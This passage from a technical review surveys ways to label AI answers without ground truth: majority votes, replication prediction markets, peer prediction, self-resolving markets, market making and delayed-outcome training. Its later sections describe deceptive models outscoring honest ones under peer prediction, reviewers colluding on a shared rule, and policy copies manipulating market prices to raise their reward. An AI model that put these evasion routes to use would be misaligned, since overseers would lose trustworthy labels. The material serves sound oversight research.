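where δ is the size of the initial preference, λ is how strongly it moves each answer, and G is smaller when the model starts out more confident. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter.

The theory fits a finding by He and colleagues that training was stable with 128 questions or fewer but not with 512 or more. Ding prevented collapse in a small model by removing the shared preference, and the collapse returned when Ding restored the preference. But measurements taken before training did not reliably predict which runs would collapse.

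Majority votes are therefore safest when the training questions are varied and the model's mistakes have little in common. Wilson and colleagues also found that the votes must come from the current policy, because votes from the original model worked much worse. The hospital's cases might not meet the first two conditions. If the model tends to name a common disease whenever the true one is rare, its wrong votes will all favor common diseases, and adding more patients would not cancel them out.

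## Prediction markets on claims that will be settled

In a prediction market, people or models bet on whether a claim will hold up in a later test, and a low price marks the claim as probably wrong. The bettors know different things, whereas a vote among one model's repeated answers draws only on what that model knows.

Suppose a laboratory abroad agrees to run a genetic test that will settle the hospital's diagnosis in six months. Until then, doctors, technicians and several models trade contracts that each pay 1 token if the test confirms the diagnosis. If the contracts trade at 0.2, the traders collectively give the diagnosis about a 20% chance. This market needs a test that will eventually happen. Without one, the organiser has to base payments on how the traders' reports compare with each other.

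### How bets set the price

In a small market, a trader who wants to sell may find nobody to buy. Organisers therefore often use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. Many of these programs follow the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which also underlies the arbitrage measure used in consistency checks. A trader who moves the price from p₀ to p earns

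b ln(p/p₀) if the claim holds, and b ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it fails,

where the scale b sets how much money is at stake. Moving the price from 0.5 to 0.2 gains b ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47b if the claim fails and loses b ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92b if it holds. The bet is worth making only if the trader thinks the claim has less than a 34% chance of holding, since 0.47/(0.47 + 0.92) = 0.34.

Traders expect to earn less if they exaggerate. A trader who believes the chance is 30% expects to earn 0.082b by moving the price to 0.3, but only 0.054b by moving it to 0.2. The formula is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting its actual estimate.

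The market can also combine doubts held by different traders. Suppose a doctor notices that the patient lacks a typical symptom and moves the price from 0.5 to 0.33. A technician who distrusts the enzyme measurement then moves it from 0.33 to 0.2. If the diagnosis proves wrong, the doctor earns 0.29b and the technician 0.18b, for a total of 0.47b, the same as a single trader would earn for the whole move. Neither has to explain the doubt or convince a judge. The organiser pays only for the overall movement, so a market that opens at 0.5 costs at most b ln 2, or 0.69b, per claim.

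### From a price to a negative label

To get a negative label, the overseer picks a threshold and rejects every claim priced below it. The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Let M be the cost of a missed error and R the cost of a false rejection. If the price p is an accurate probability, rejecting the claim costs pR on average and accepting it costs (1 − p)M. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

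p < M/(M + R).

If missing a wrong diagnosis is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the hospital should reject any diagnosis priced below 0.5. If a wrong diagnosis would lead to a dangerous treatment and missing it is four times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the threshold rises to 0.8. If rejecting a correct diagnosis is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.2.

### Betting on replications

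Most of the evidence about such labels comes from scientific replication, in which researchers repeat a published study with new data. They usually count the replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in psychology, economics and social science, covering 103 findings. The traders, mostly academics, could read the original papers and the replication plans, and had filled in a survey about each finding before trading began. About half of the findings failed to replicate. The table compares three ways of predicting which ones would fail. The counts in the last row are derived from the paper's reported replication rates, which were 28% for findings with p-values above 0.005 and 74% for those below.

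| Rule for predicting failure | Findings labelled | Label precision | Share of the 53 failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price below 0.5 | 31 | 90% | 53% |
| Average survey answer below 0.5 | 22 | 91% | 38% |
| Original p-value above 0.005 | 57 | 72% | 77% |

Findings with low prices usually failed to replicate, but nearly half of the failures had prices above 0.5. The p-value rule needs no traders and was right about 75 of the 103 findings, the same number as the market. It caught more failures but rejected 16 findings that replicated, while the market rejected only three. Paying for a market therefore makes most sense when false rejections are harmful.

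A newer study, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), found that market prices correlated with outcomes at 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69), compared with 0.58 in the pooled data. The markets covered 28 classic experiments in social psychology and decision making, of which 16 (57%) replicated, against a predicted 70%.

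With a threshold of 0.5, the market was right about 18 of the 28 studies. A forecast that every study would replicate would have been right about 16, so the studies priced below 0.5 included only two more failed replications than successful ones. The lowest price was 0.35, so an overseer who rejected only claims priced below 0.2 would have rejected none. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that markets can complement replications but not replace them.

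### Decision markets

Testing every claim is often too expensive, so an organiser may want to use the prices to choose which claims to test. Researchers call this a decision market. The problem is that bets on untested claims never settle. Suppose the hospital will test only its lowest-priced diagnoses, and a technician knows that one priced at 0.7 is wrong. Betting against it earns the technician nothing unless the price falls far enough for the hospital to test it. Traders would therefore concentrate on claims that are likely to be tested, and the prices of the others would carry little information.

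The remedy is to test some of the remaining claims at random and raise the payout on those chosen to offset the low chance of selection. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues did this with 41 online experiments published between 2015 and 2018. They promised to replicate the 12 with the lowest prices, the 12 with the highest, and two chosen at random from the other 17. A correct contract paid 1 token in the first two groups and 8.5 tokens for the random pair. Each of the 17 had a 2/17 chance of selection, and 2/17 × 8.5 = 1, so a correct contract was worth the same on average in every group.

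The fix becomes less attractive when tests are scarce. If the hospital tested only two of 82 remaining diagnoses at random, each correct contract on a tested diagnosis would have to pay 41 tokens. A correct contract would still pay 1 token on average, but it would usually pay nothing, which could put off cautious traders.

Of the 12 lowest-priced experiments, eight failed to replicate, so labeling all 12 as wrong would have had a precision of 67%. Their average market price implied a 30% chance of replication, close to the 33% that did replicate. Of the 12 highest-priced experiments, only two failed. The two experiments picked at random also failed. Because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest-priced group's replication rate runs from 10% to 65%. The prices were available long before the outcomes, since trading closed in November 2021 and the last replication finished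 in October 2023. An overseer who can wait that long could train on the outcomes directly.

The result also depends on what counts as failure. Holzmeister and colleagues tried another criterion, under which a replication fails if its effect differs significantly from the original. This changed the verdict on nine of the 26 studies. Six of the 12 highest-priced experiments now failed, compared with three of the 12 lowest-priced. An imprecise original study passes this test easily because its result is compatible with a wide range of effects.

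The traders had bet on statistical significance, so the second criterion doesn't show that they forecast badly. But a price predicts only the outcome that the contract specifies. A commentator in Ahart (2026), *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, warns that a market price may reflect the wording of a contract. The hospital's contract might fail because of a damaged blood sample even if the diagnosis is right. A replication can also fail when the original finding is right, because a study designed with 90% power misses a real effect of the expected size one time in ten.

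### The SCORE forecasts

The largest test of forecasts about research came from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences and tried to replicate 164 of the papers. About half replicated.

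*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports two teams' forecasts for 3,000 papers. One team, Replication Markets, used surveys and trading. The other, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim before giving probabilities, which the team then combined. Mody and colleagues checked both sets of forecasts against 37 high-powered replications. The table gives the median result for each team, with the range in brackets. AUC is the chance that a claim that replicated had a higher forecast than one that failed, so guessing would score 0.5.

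| Team | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 73% (68–76%) |
| repliCATS | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) | 68% (59–78%) |

The accuracies differ by about two of the 37 claims, so the test gives little reason to prefer trading to discussion. An accuracy of 73% also doesn't measure how reliable the low prices were. In the pooled study, prices and p-values both reached 73% accuracy, but label precision was 90% for prices and 72% for p-values.

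A wider comparison, *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. Correlations between replication outcomes and the various human and machine predictions ranged from −0.10 to 0.47, with a median of 0.23.

### How much trading a price needs

A market with few trades may close before informed traders have corrected the price. In the pooled study, each finding drew between 26 and 193 trades, with an average of 76. Gordon and colleagues estimate that the first 69 trades brought 90% of the eventual reduction in error. The first hour brought 65% of the improvement, and the last trades were mostly noise. Keeping a market open longer would therefore help less than attracting enough traders at the start.

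Human prediction markets are impractical for labelling a training set. Zhu and colleagues' experiment on penalties needed labels for 60,000 answers per pass, which would take about 4.1 million trades at 69 trades per answer. The 162 traders in Holzmeister and colleagues' market made 4,412 trades in two weeks.

Traders' budgets also limit how much they can contribute. Each trader in that market received 100 tokens, worth $50, to spread over 41 studies, and b was 100. Moving a single study from 0.5 to 0.2 put 92 tokens at risk, so a trader with strong doubts about several studies could not fully express them all. A smaller b would let each trader move prices further with the same tokens, including traders who are mistaken.

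### Automated forecasters

Models could supply far more forecasts than people. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer et al., 2026) describes three early systems from the SCORE programme, including a market in which all the traders were bots. The systems failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. Their developers designed them to predict experts' assessments, so the systems may have learned what experts find credible instead of what replicates.

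Chakravorti and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, found that adding people to an artificial market matched or improved its performance in most cases. According to a review on PREreview, the purely artificial market priced all 30 test claims between about 0.62 and 0.76. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore have produced no negative labels. A higher threshold would produce some, but the overseer would need known outcomes to tell whether price differences within such a narrow range are meaningful.

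The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition in three rounds, starting in 2025. Teams received past replication results for training and gave each new claim a score between 0 and 1. The organisers judged the teams by their Brier scores, where lower is better and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. The last two columns of the table show the failure rates among all claims and among the 20% of claims that the teams scored lowest.

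| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | All claims that failed | Lowest-scored fifth that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 48% | about half |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45% | 67% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 54% | 71% |

In the first round, low scores carried almost no information. In the second, rejecting the lowest-scoring fifth of claims would have given a label precision of 67%, compared with 45% for rejecting claims at random. This advantage fell from 22 points to 17 in the third round. These figures somewhat overstate performance because they use each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known.

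*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66, and that the best models in the second round matched or beat some earlier efforts to predict the same claims. In its report on that round, the Center for Open Science set consistent Brier scores below 0.20 as the target automated forecasts would need to reach before they could be a practical way to evaluate research.

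### Optimism about published claims

Forecasters usually expect too many published claims to hold up. In the pooled study, the average price was 0.63, but only 49% of findings replicated. The economics project had an average price of 0.75 and a replication rate of 61%. This optimism causes missed errors because it lifts the prices of doubtful claims above the threshold. Some of the gap may come from the replications themselves, since two of the four projects had limited power and may have failed to detect real effects.

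An overseer could correct for optimism by raising the threshold. If every price were 14 points too high, a claim with an even chance of holding would trade at 0.64, so the threshold should move from 0.5 to 0.64. But estimating the bias requires claims with known outcomes, and the bias may differ on new ones. Holzmeister and colleagues' market showed little optimism bias. Its highest-priced group of claims had a predicted replication rate of 87% and an actual rate of 83%, while its lowest-priced group replicated slightly more often than predicted. A correction learned from the pooled study would have made those forecasts worse.

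The third round of the automated competition may show the same problem. Teams had learned from rounds in which 52% and 55% of claims replicated, but the new claims came from health behaviour research, and only 46% of them replicated. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams' scores may have stayed anchored to the earlier rates. A model's accuracy could also change during training, so the hospital would have to keep checking its threshold against recent cases.

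### Manipulating the price

Someone who wants a claim accepted can buy contracts to raise its price. Many economists expected other traders to reverse such a move quickly, since they could profit from a wrong price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 markets on the website Manifold. They randomly assigned each market to a bet that raised the price by five percentage points, a bet that lowered it by five, or no bet. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

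Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Prices were harder to manipulate in markets with more traders and more trading, and when another platform also gave a probability for the same question. Winnings on Manifold could go only to charity, so Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars, with broadly similar results.

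One explanation is that traders treat the price as evidence. Someone who sees a claim's price rise from 0.48 to 0.53 may assume that the buyer knew something. If claims priced below 0.5 are labeled wrong, that rise would remove the label. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a much larger jump would look less plausible and so be less likely to last.

Another reason may be that the scoring rule rewards traders little for correcting small errors. Suppose a claim has an even chance of holding, and a manipulator moves its price from 0.50 to 0.55 in a market with b = 100, as in Holzmeister and colleagues' market. The manipulator gains 9.5 tokens if the claim holds and loses 10.5 if it fails, an average loss of half a token, or 25 cents. A trader who knows the true chance and moves the price back can expect to gain the same 25 cents, which is hardly worth the effort of investigating the claim. Manifold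 uses a different pricing rule, but correcting small errors probably earns little there too.

Training a policy on market prices increases the incentive to manipulate them, because a higher price brings a higher reward. If copies of the policy can trade, they could learn to buy contracts on the policy's answers. Barring them from the market would remove the most direct route to manipulation. Doubling b would double both the manipulator's expected loss and the reward for correcting the price, but it would also double the most the organiser might have to pay on each claim.

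## Scoring reports against each other when nothing settles the claim

Suppose the laboratory abroad withdraws its offer of a genetic test, and no later event will show whether the patient has the disease the model diagnosed. The hospital can still pay several doctors, or use several models, to review the diagnosis and report "correct" or "wrong".

### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme pays a reviewer one token whenever their report matches another reviewer's. Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 payment schemes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and traces this one to a 2004 computer game in which two players saw the same image and scored when they typed the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the partner probably won't know the species. The scheme therefore pays people to guess what others will say and to withhold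 what only they know.

Giving reviewers a token whenever their reports match also rewards reports made without any review. Suppose 80% of the model's diagnoses are correct, and two informed reviewers each judge a diagnosis correctly 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. Their reports match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A third reviewer says "correct" every time without opening the file. Since an informed reviewer says "correct" in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases, the third earns an average of 0.74 tokens each time their reports are compared. If all three always say "correct", each earns a full token every time, and the hospital gets no negative labels.

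### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays for information instead of agreement. In one version, a reviewer who reports A earns, for each other reviewer's report B,

score = ln P(B given A) − ln P(B).

The score is positive if knowing A makes B easier to predict. The table shows the scores of the two informed reviewers.

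| Reviewer's report | Other's report | How often | P(B) | P(B given A) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 65% | 74% | 88% | +0.17 |
| Correct | Wrong | 9% | 26% | 12% | −0.76 |
| Wrong | Correct | 9% | 74% | 35% | −0.76 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 17% | 26% | 65% | +0.92 |

Each informed reviewer scores 0.13 on average against the other. The reviewer who always says "correct" scores zero, even if everyone else does the same, because a report that never changes doesn't help predict anything. But if the two informed reviewers both swapped the words "correct" and "wrong", they would still score 0.13, so the score can't show which word means what.

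Miller's version requires the organiser to know in advance how likely each report is. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids this by also asking reviewers what share of the others will give each answer. Prelec's original version needs a large group.

Another approach scores forecasts against a stand-in for the truth, such as the average of everyone's forecasts. Surrogate scoring also corrects for the stand-in's mistakes. Suppose the stand-in is a yes-or-no answer that is wrong 10% of the time, whichever answer is true. If a forecast would score S if the stand-in is right and S′ if it is wrong, the organiser gives it (0.9S − 0.1S′)/0.8, and the errors cancel on average. But the organiser must know the error rate, and the stand-in's mistakes must be unrelated to the forecaster's.

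Experiments with people give these schemes limited support. In one that Lehmann describes, online workers played a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly and soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than true ones, while workers on a flat fee were more honest. In another, 1,284 people answered forecasting questions, and those whose pay depended on predicting expert forecasters' answers were more accurate than those without such an incentive. They may have treated the experts as a good guide to the truth, which they might not do with their peers. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend using the schemes in practice.

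### A market settled by its last forecast

Peer prediction scores reports but does not combine them. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that does both. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give a new probability. After each forecast the market stops with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. A trader who moved the forecast from p₀ to p earns

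r ln(p/p₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

A doctor who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.3 gains 0.25 if the final forecast is 0.1 and loses 0.34 if it is 0.8. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so traders can't profit by all giving the same uninformative answer.

The last trader has seen the most information, but has also seen the forecasts that r will score. A doctor could therefore exaggerate in order to pull r along. To prevent this, Srinivasan and colleagues pay the last k traders a flat fee, so that at least k traders follow anyone whose pay depends on r. The evidence these later traders bring dilutes the doctor's influence. The difference between a trader's honest probability and the last forecast that the trader expects is at most

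¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)ᵏ,

where η is the smallest chance of any piece of private evidence turning up, and δ measures how well each trader's evidence separates true claims from false ones. If each trader's evidence points the right way 90% of the time, 11 later traders keep the difference below one percentage point. At 80% it takes 21 traders, and at 60% it takes 149.

If k is large enough, no trader can expect to gain by misreporting while the others are honest. But as in peer prediction, the traders could all swap "yes" and "no", and none would have a reason to stop. Srinivasan and colleagues prove their results mathematically and leave experiments to future work.

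### Where similar models break the assumptions

The proof rests on five assumptions, and models trained on similar data violate some of them.

| Assumption | Models trained on similar data |
|---|---|
| Traders start from the same prior beliefs and know it | Plausible for copies of one model, though the shared beliefs may be wrong |
| Traders are rational and maximise their average pay | Doubtful, since models' forecasts often contradict each other |
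| Different evidence leads to different forecasts | Fails if a model gives the same probability whatever it notices |
| Once the truth is fixed, traders' evidence is independent | Fails if the models have learned the same mistake |
| Every trader brings some minimum of new evidence | Fails for copies that read the same patient record in the same way |

The most serious problem arises when the models' mistakes are not independent. Suppose the odds on a diagnosis start even, and three models that are each right 80% of the time all support it. If their mistakes are independent, the odds become 4³ = 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. If all three rely on the same misleading textbook, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one model's answer, so the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. A last trader who assumes independence will still forecast 98%, and the market will then reward everyone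 who moved the forecast toward that number.

### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to written answers, using a small language model, called the expert, to calculate probabilities. The researchers give the expert a few earlier questions with two participants' answers, then a new question with only the first participant's answer. They measure the probability that the expert assigns, word by word, to the second participant's answer. They then repeat the measurement without the first participant's answer to the new question. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the first participant's score, which can be calculated without the expert identifying the right answer.

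The training experiment used 37,079 questions on subjects from mathematics to law. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive, and the only expert had 135 million parameters. This training restored most of the lost accuracy, and more of it than training on a 7-billion-parameter judge's ratings did. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so the experiment shows that peer prediction can undo deception but doesn't show that it can teach a model new answers.

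The researchers also compared honest and deceptive versions of the same models. Peer-prediction scores distinguished the two better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. A judge's ratings were worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert has to rely on the first answer to predict the second, while an expert able to solve the problem can predict the second unaided. A misleading first answer therefore harms the weak expert's prediction more and earns a lower score.

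The pattern varied across 36 pairings in a separate test, with the honest version outscoring the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. The highest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter expert scoring 1.5-billion-parameter participants.

Detecting deception is also easier than detecting mistakes. The next table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether individual answers were correct, where zero means no relationship. The participants were models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

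| Expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no measure tend to be low even for a good score. That does not explain the negative values, where correct answers scored slightly worse than wrong ones. Averaged over whole subjects, a model's score correlated more strongly with its accuracy, at 0.50. The correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

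### Shared errors and coordination

Under the study's main theorem, a participant cannot expect to gain by lying if all the other participants and experts are honest and everyone has the same prior beliefs. A further theorem allows different priors, and with enough participants and experts, any expected gain from lying is small. For four answer options and fairly moderate disagreement (with the paper's two measures of variability totaling 1), limiting the gain to 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 720 participants and 720 experts. The training experiment had four participants and one expert.

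"Honest" in these theorems means that a model reports what it believes. If every model wrongly believes that the patient has Wilson's disease, honest models will all say so, and the theorems don't protect against that shared mistake.

A model with better knowledge can sometimes still earn a good score. In a talk about the work, Qiu and colleagues asked how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is 3, but the correct answer is 4, because travelling around the larger circle adds a turn. People who know this can predict that others will say 3, but people who say 3 are unlikely to predict that others will say 4. Similarly, a report that explains why the rare metabolic disease looks like Wilson's disease might help an expert predict the other models' mistake. But knowledge unrelated to anyone else's report earns no reward, so a model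 has no incentive to share it. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group, in which no model can be sure that it alone knows something, but they describe this as a heuristic, not a robust solution.

The theorems also cover only cases where one reviewer lies. Suppose the two informed reviewers agree to reject every diagnosis of a rare disease (26% of the total) and accept the rest. Their reports always match, and each reviewer scores 0.57 on average, over four times the score for honest work. This works only if the expert doesn't notice the rule, because an expert that knew it could predict each report from the diagnosis alone, and both scores would fall to zero. A weak expert may therefore be easier to exploit with a shared rule, even though it may be harder to deceive with a single false answer.

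In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants outscored honest ones whenever at least two of the four were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants stayed ahead when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The deceptive participants were instructed to deceive but not trained to coordinate.

### Predicting where a person's opinion will settle

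*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes using a person's final opinion in place of an outcome. The method trains two models. The market maker predicts what a person will say about a question after reading all the relevant arguments, and the trader writes whichever argument will move that prediction most. They take turns until the prediction stops moving. The person then reads the arguments and answers. Training rewards the market maker for predicting this answer accurately, and the trader for how far each argument moved the prediction. After training, the developers keep only the market maker.

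For example, the market maker might predict an 80% chance that the doctors will accept a diagnosis of Wilson's disease. The trader points out that the patient has a normal level of ceruloplasmin, a protein that Wilson's disease usually lowers, and the prediction falls to 30%. The trader adds that inflammation can raise the level back to normal, and the prediction rises to 65%. If no other argument would change the prediction, the market maker's answer is 65%. Each reward has to depend only on the next change in the prediction, or the trader could earn more by releasing its information in small pieces.

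A stable prediction means that the trader has run out of arguments that would change the doctors' minds, but the doctors may still be wrong. If the patient has the rare metabolic disease but the doctors find every argument for it unconvincing, the prediction still settles at 65% for a false diagnosis. Hubinger acknowledges that people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones.

Hubinger's main reply is to let each trader cross-examine a saved copy of the previous trader. A trader that exposes a lie moves the prediction back and earns a reward, which should teach traders not to lie. This doesn't help when the trader who made a false argument believes it, or when the doctors can't follow the correction.

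A different objection, from a comment on Hubinger's post, is that the person has to reach the conclusion from the arguments without trusting their source. Suppose the task is to add 1,000 numbers and each argument can add only two. A debate can narrow a dispute to one faulty addition in about ten steps, but in market making the person would have to read 999 additions. One reply is to let an argument cite the market maker's own totals for each half of the list, so the person adds only two numbers. That works if every question breaks down into smaller ones that the person can eventually check. Otherwise, two false answers can support each other, as when "8 − 5 = 2" and "2 + 5 = 8" each rest on the other.

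It is also unclear whether training would reach a stable prediction. Once the market maker predicts accurately from the start, the trader gets no reward, so training might teach the trader to vary its arguments unpredictably.

### Information that costs too much to defend

The timing of the reward affects what a model reveals. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which one fact raises the estimated chance of an event from 10% to 40%, but a second fact puts the first in context and lowers the estimate to 20%. Under a logarithmic score, a buyer who sees only the first fact values it at 0.31, while a buyer who sees both values them at 0.04. A seller who is paid immediately would therefore leave out the second fact.

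Their remedy extends market making beyond yes-or-no decisions. Copies of a model keep adding information until no copy can increase its expected reward by adding more. The person then judges the value of each contribution using everything the copies have revealed.

The best information can still stay hidden. In their counterexample, the right answer to a choice is worth 1 unit more than the wrong one. An easy objection would discredit the fact that supports the right answer, and a copy would have to give up 100 units to rebut the objection. No copy would do that, so none reveals the fact. The case for the rare metabolic disease could fail in the same way if a one-line objection took an hour of biochemistry to answer. The absence of an argument for a diagnosis is therefore weak evidence against it.

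### An experiment with models as traders

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025, *From Competition to Coordination*) tried a simplified version of market making without a person or any training. The same model played both the market maker, which judged a claim and gave a probability, and the trader, which argued for the largest possible change in that probability. The exchange ended after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the first judgement to the last, in percentage points.

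| Models | TruthfulQA | Everyday dilemmas | General knowledge | Basic moral judgements | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

The Qwen models improved in 33 of their 35 tests, but the other models got worse in 20 of 45. The market may also have contributed little to the gains. The baseline was a single first answer, and no condition had the model reconsider its answer without a trader, so some of the improvement could come from extra thinking. The stopping rule could end a run while the model was still undecided, for example at 0.45, 0.55 and 0.50.

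Gho and colleagues note that they did not test deceptive traders. The market maker also predicted its own later judgement instead of a person's, so the experiment does not show whether Hubinger's method would find a person's settled opinion.

### What a low score supports

When the two informed reviewers disagree about a diagnosis, both score −0.76, although one of them must be right. Labelling both as wrong would give a label precision of 50%, as it would for any contradictory pair of answers. A low score shows only that a report did not help predict the other reports, not that it is false.

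The hospital could get a better negative label when two reviewers reject the same diagnosis. If their mistakes are independent, a diagnosis that both reject is wrong 95% of the time. But if both reject every rare disease, their agreement is no evidence of whether the patient has one, and they would score higher than honest reviewers.

The hospital could average the scores over many cases to help find reviewers who aren't reading the files. A low score on a single case is a reason to ask the reviewer for evidence, because they may have been careless or may be the only one who recognised the disease.

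## Grading by delayed outcomes

Later evidence may settle the diagnosis even without a genetic test. The patient may develop a symptom that only one of the possible diseases causes, or a biopsy may show how much copper is in the liver. The hospital could store the model's diagnosis and label it once such evidence arrives. Unlike a judge's verdict, this label uses information that nobody had when the model answered.

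To train on such labels, the overseer saves each answer with all the information available to the model at the time. Once the outcome is known, the overseer grades the saved answer and updates the model. Most experiments use forecasts of public events, because many such events are resolved every day.

Developers can get the outcomes in two ways. In a replay, they hide everything published after a chosen date, ask the model to forecast events that have since happened, and grade the forecasts at once. In a live system, they ask about unresolved events and wait for the outcomes. Replays are much faster, but the hidden information may leak to the model.

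### Training on past events

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. For each question, they gave the model news headlines from before a chosen date and rewarded it more when its probability had a lower Brier score. They used each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass the model could have remembered the outcomes.

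*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 forecasting questions generated from news articles. A separate model used later news to decide what had happened. It had no access to the forecasts, so Qwen3-32B could not influence those decisions with persuasive reasoning.

The table shows Brier scores on later questions, where answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

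| Trained model | Test questions | Before training | After training | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.202 (OpenAI's o1) |
| Qwen3-32B | 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Qwen3-32B | 500 generated | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 (Qwen3-235B) |

The 0.190 score comes from combining seven forecasts per question. Polymarket's prices still scored much better, at 0.151. Combining seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-32B hardly changed its scores, which suggests that the trained model's gains came from training. Some of the gains probably reflect less overconfidence. On the Metaculus questions, the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 22 percentage points to 10.

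In both experiments, the researchers chose what the model read, but *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let Qwen3.5-35B search the web during training on 2,113 Polymarket questions, with filters to remove later information. On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better. Both did slightly worse than answering 50% every time, and the difference between them is too small to be meaningful with so few questions. The market prices, which the researchers hid from the models, scored 0.189. Training did improve the model's calibration, and it raised the share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast from 79% to nearly 100%.

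### Waiting for new events

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a live version in *FutureWorld*. Each evening, three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) received 500 questions whose answers would be known the next day, such as what the highest temperature in Dallas would be. The models searched the web and made forecasts, which the system stored. The following evening, the system looked up the outcomes, graded the forecasts and updated the models.

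After eight days of training, the models' accuracy, Brier scores and calibration had generally improved on the same 500 questions. But the system discarded an average of 36% of questions because it could not retrieve their outcomes after one day. The models could also look up prediction-market prices, so they may partly have learned to find other people's forecasts.

### Delayed effects of a model's own actions

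Outcomes can also grade actions. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, had models buy fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. If the wholesaler failed to deliver a restaurant's full order, the restaurant ordered less in later weeks. Only three of 16 models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. In 323 runs with customers who reacted this way, the models linked falling orders to their own failed deliveries 21% of the time. They both made that link and protected all six customers within three days only 4% of the time.

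The researchers then trained Qwen3.8-27B on recorded runs. They rewound each run to a morning between days 60 and 85 and had the model continue from there four times. A continuation counted as a success if it ended with a higher profit than the recorded run, and as a failure otherwise.

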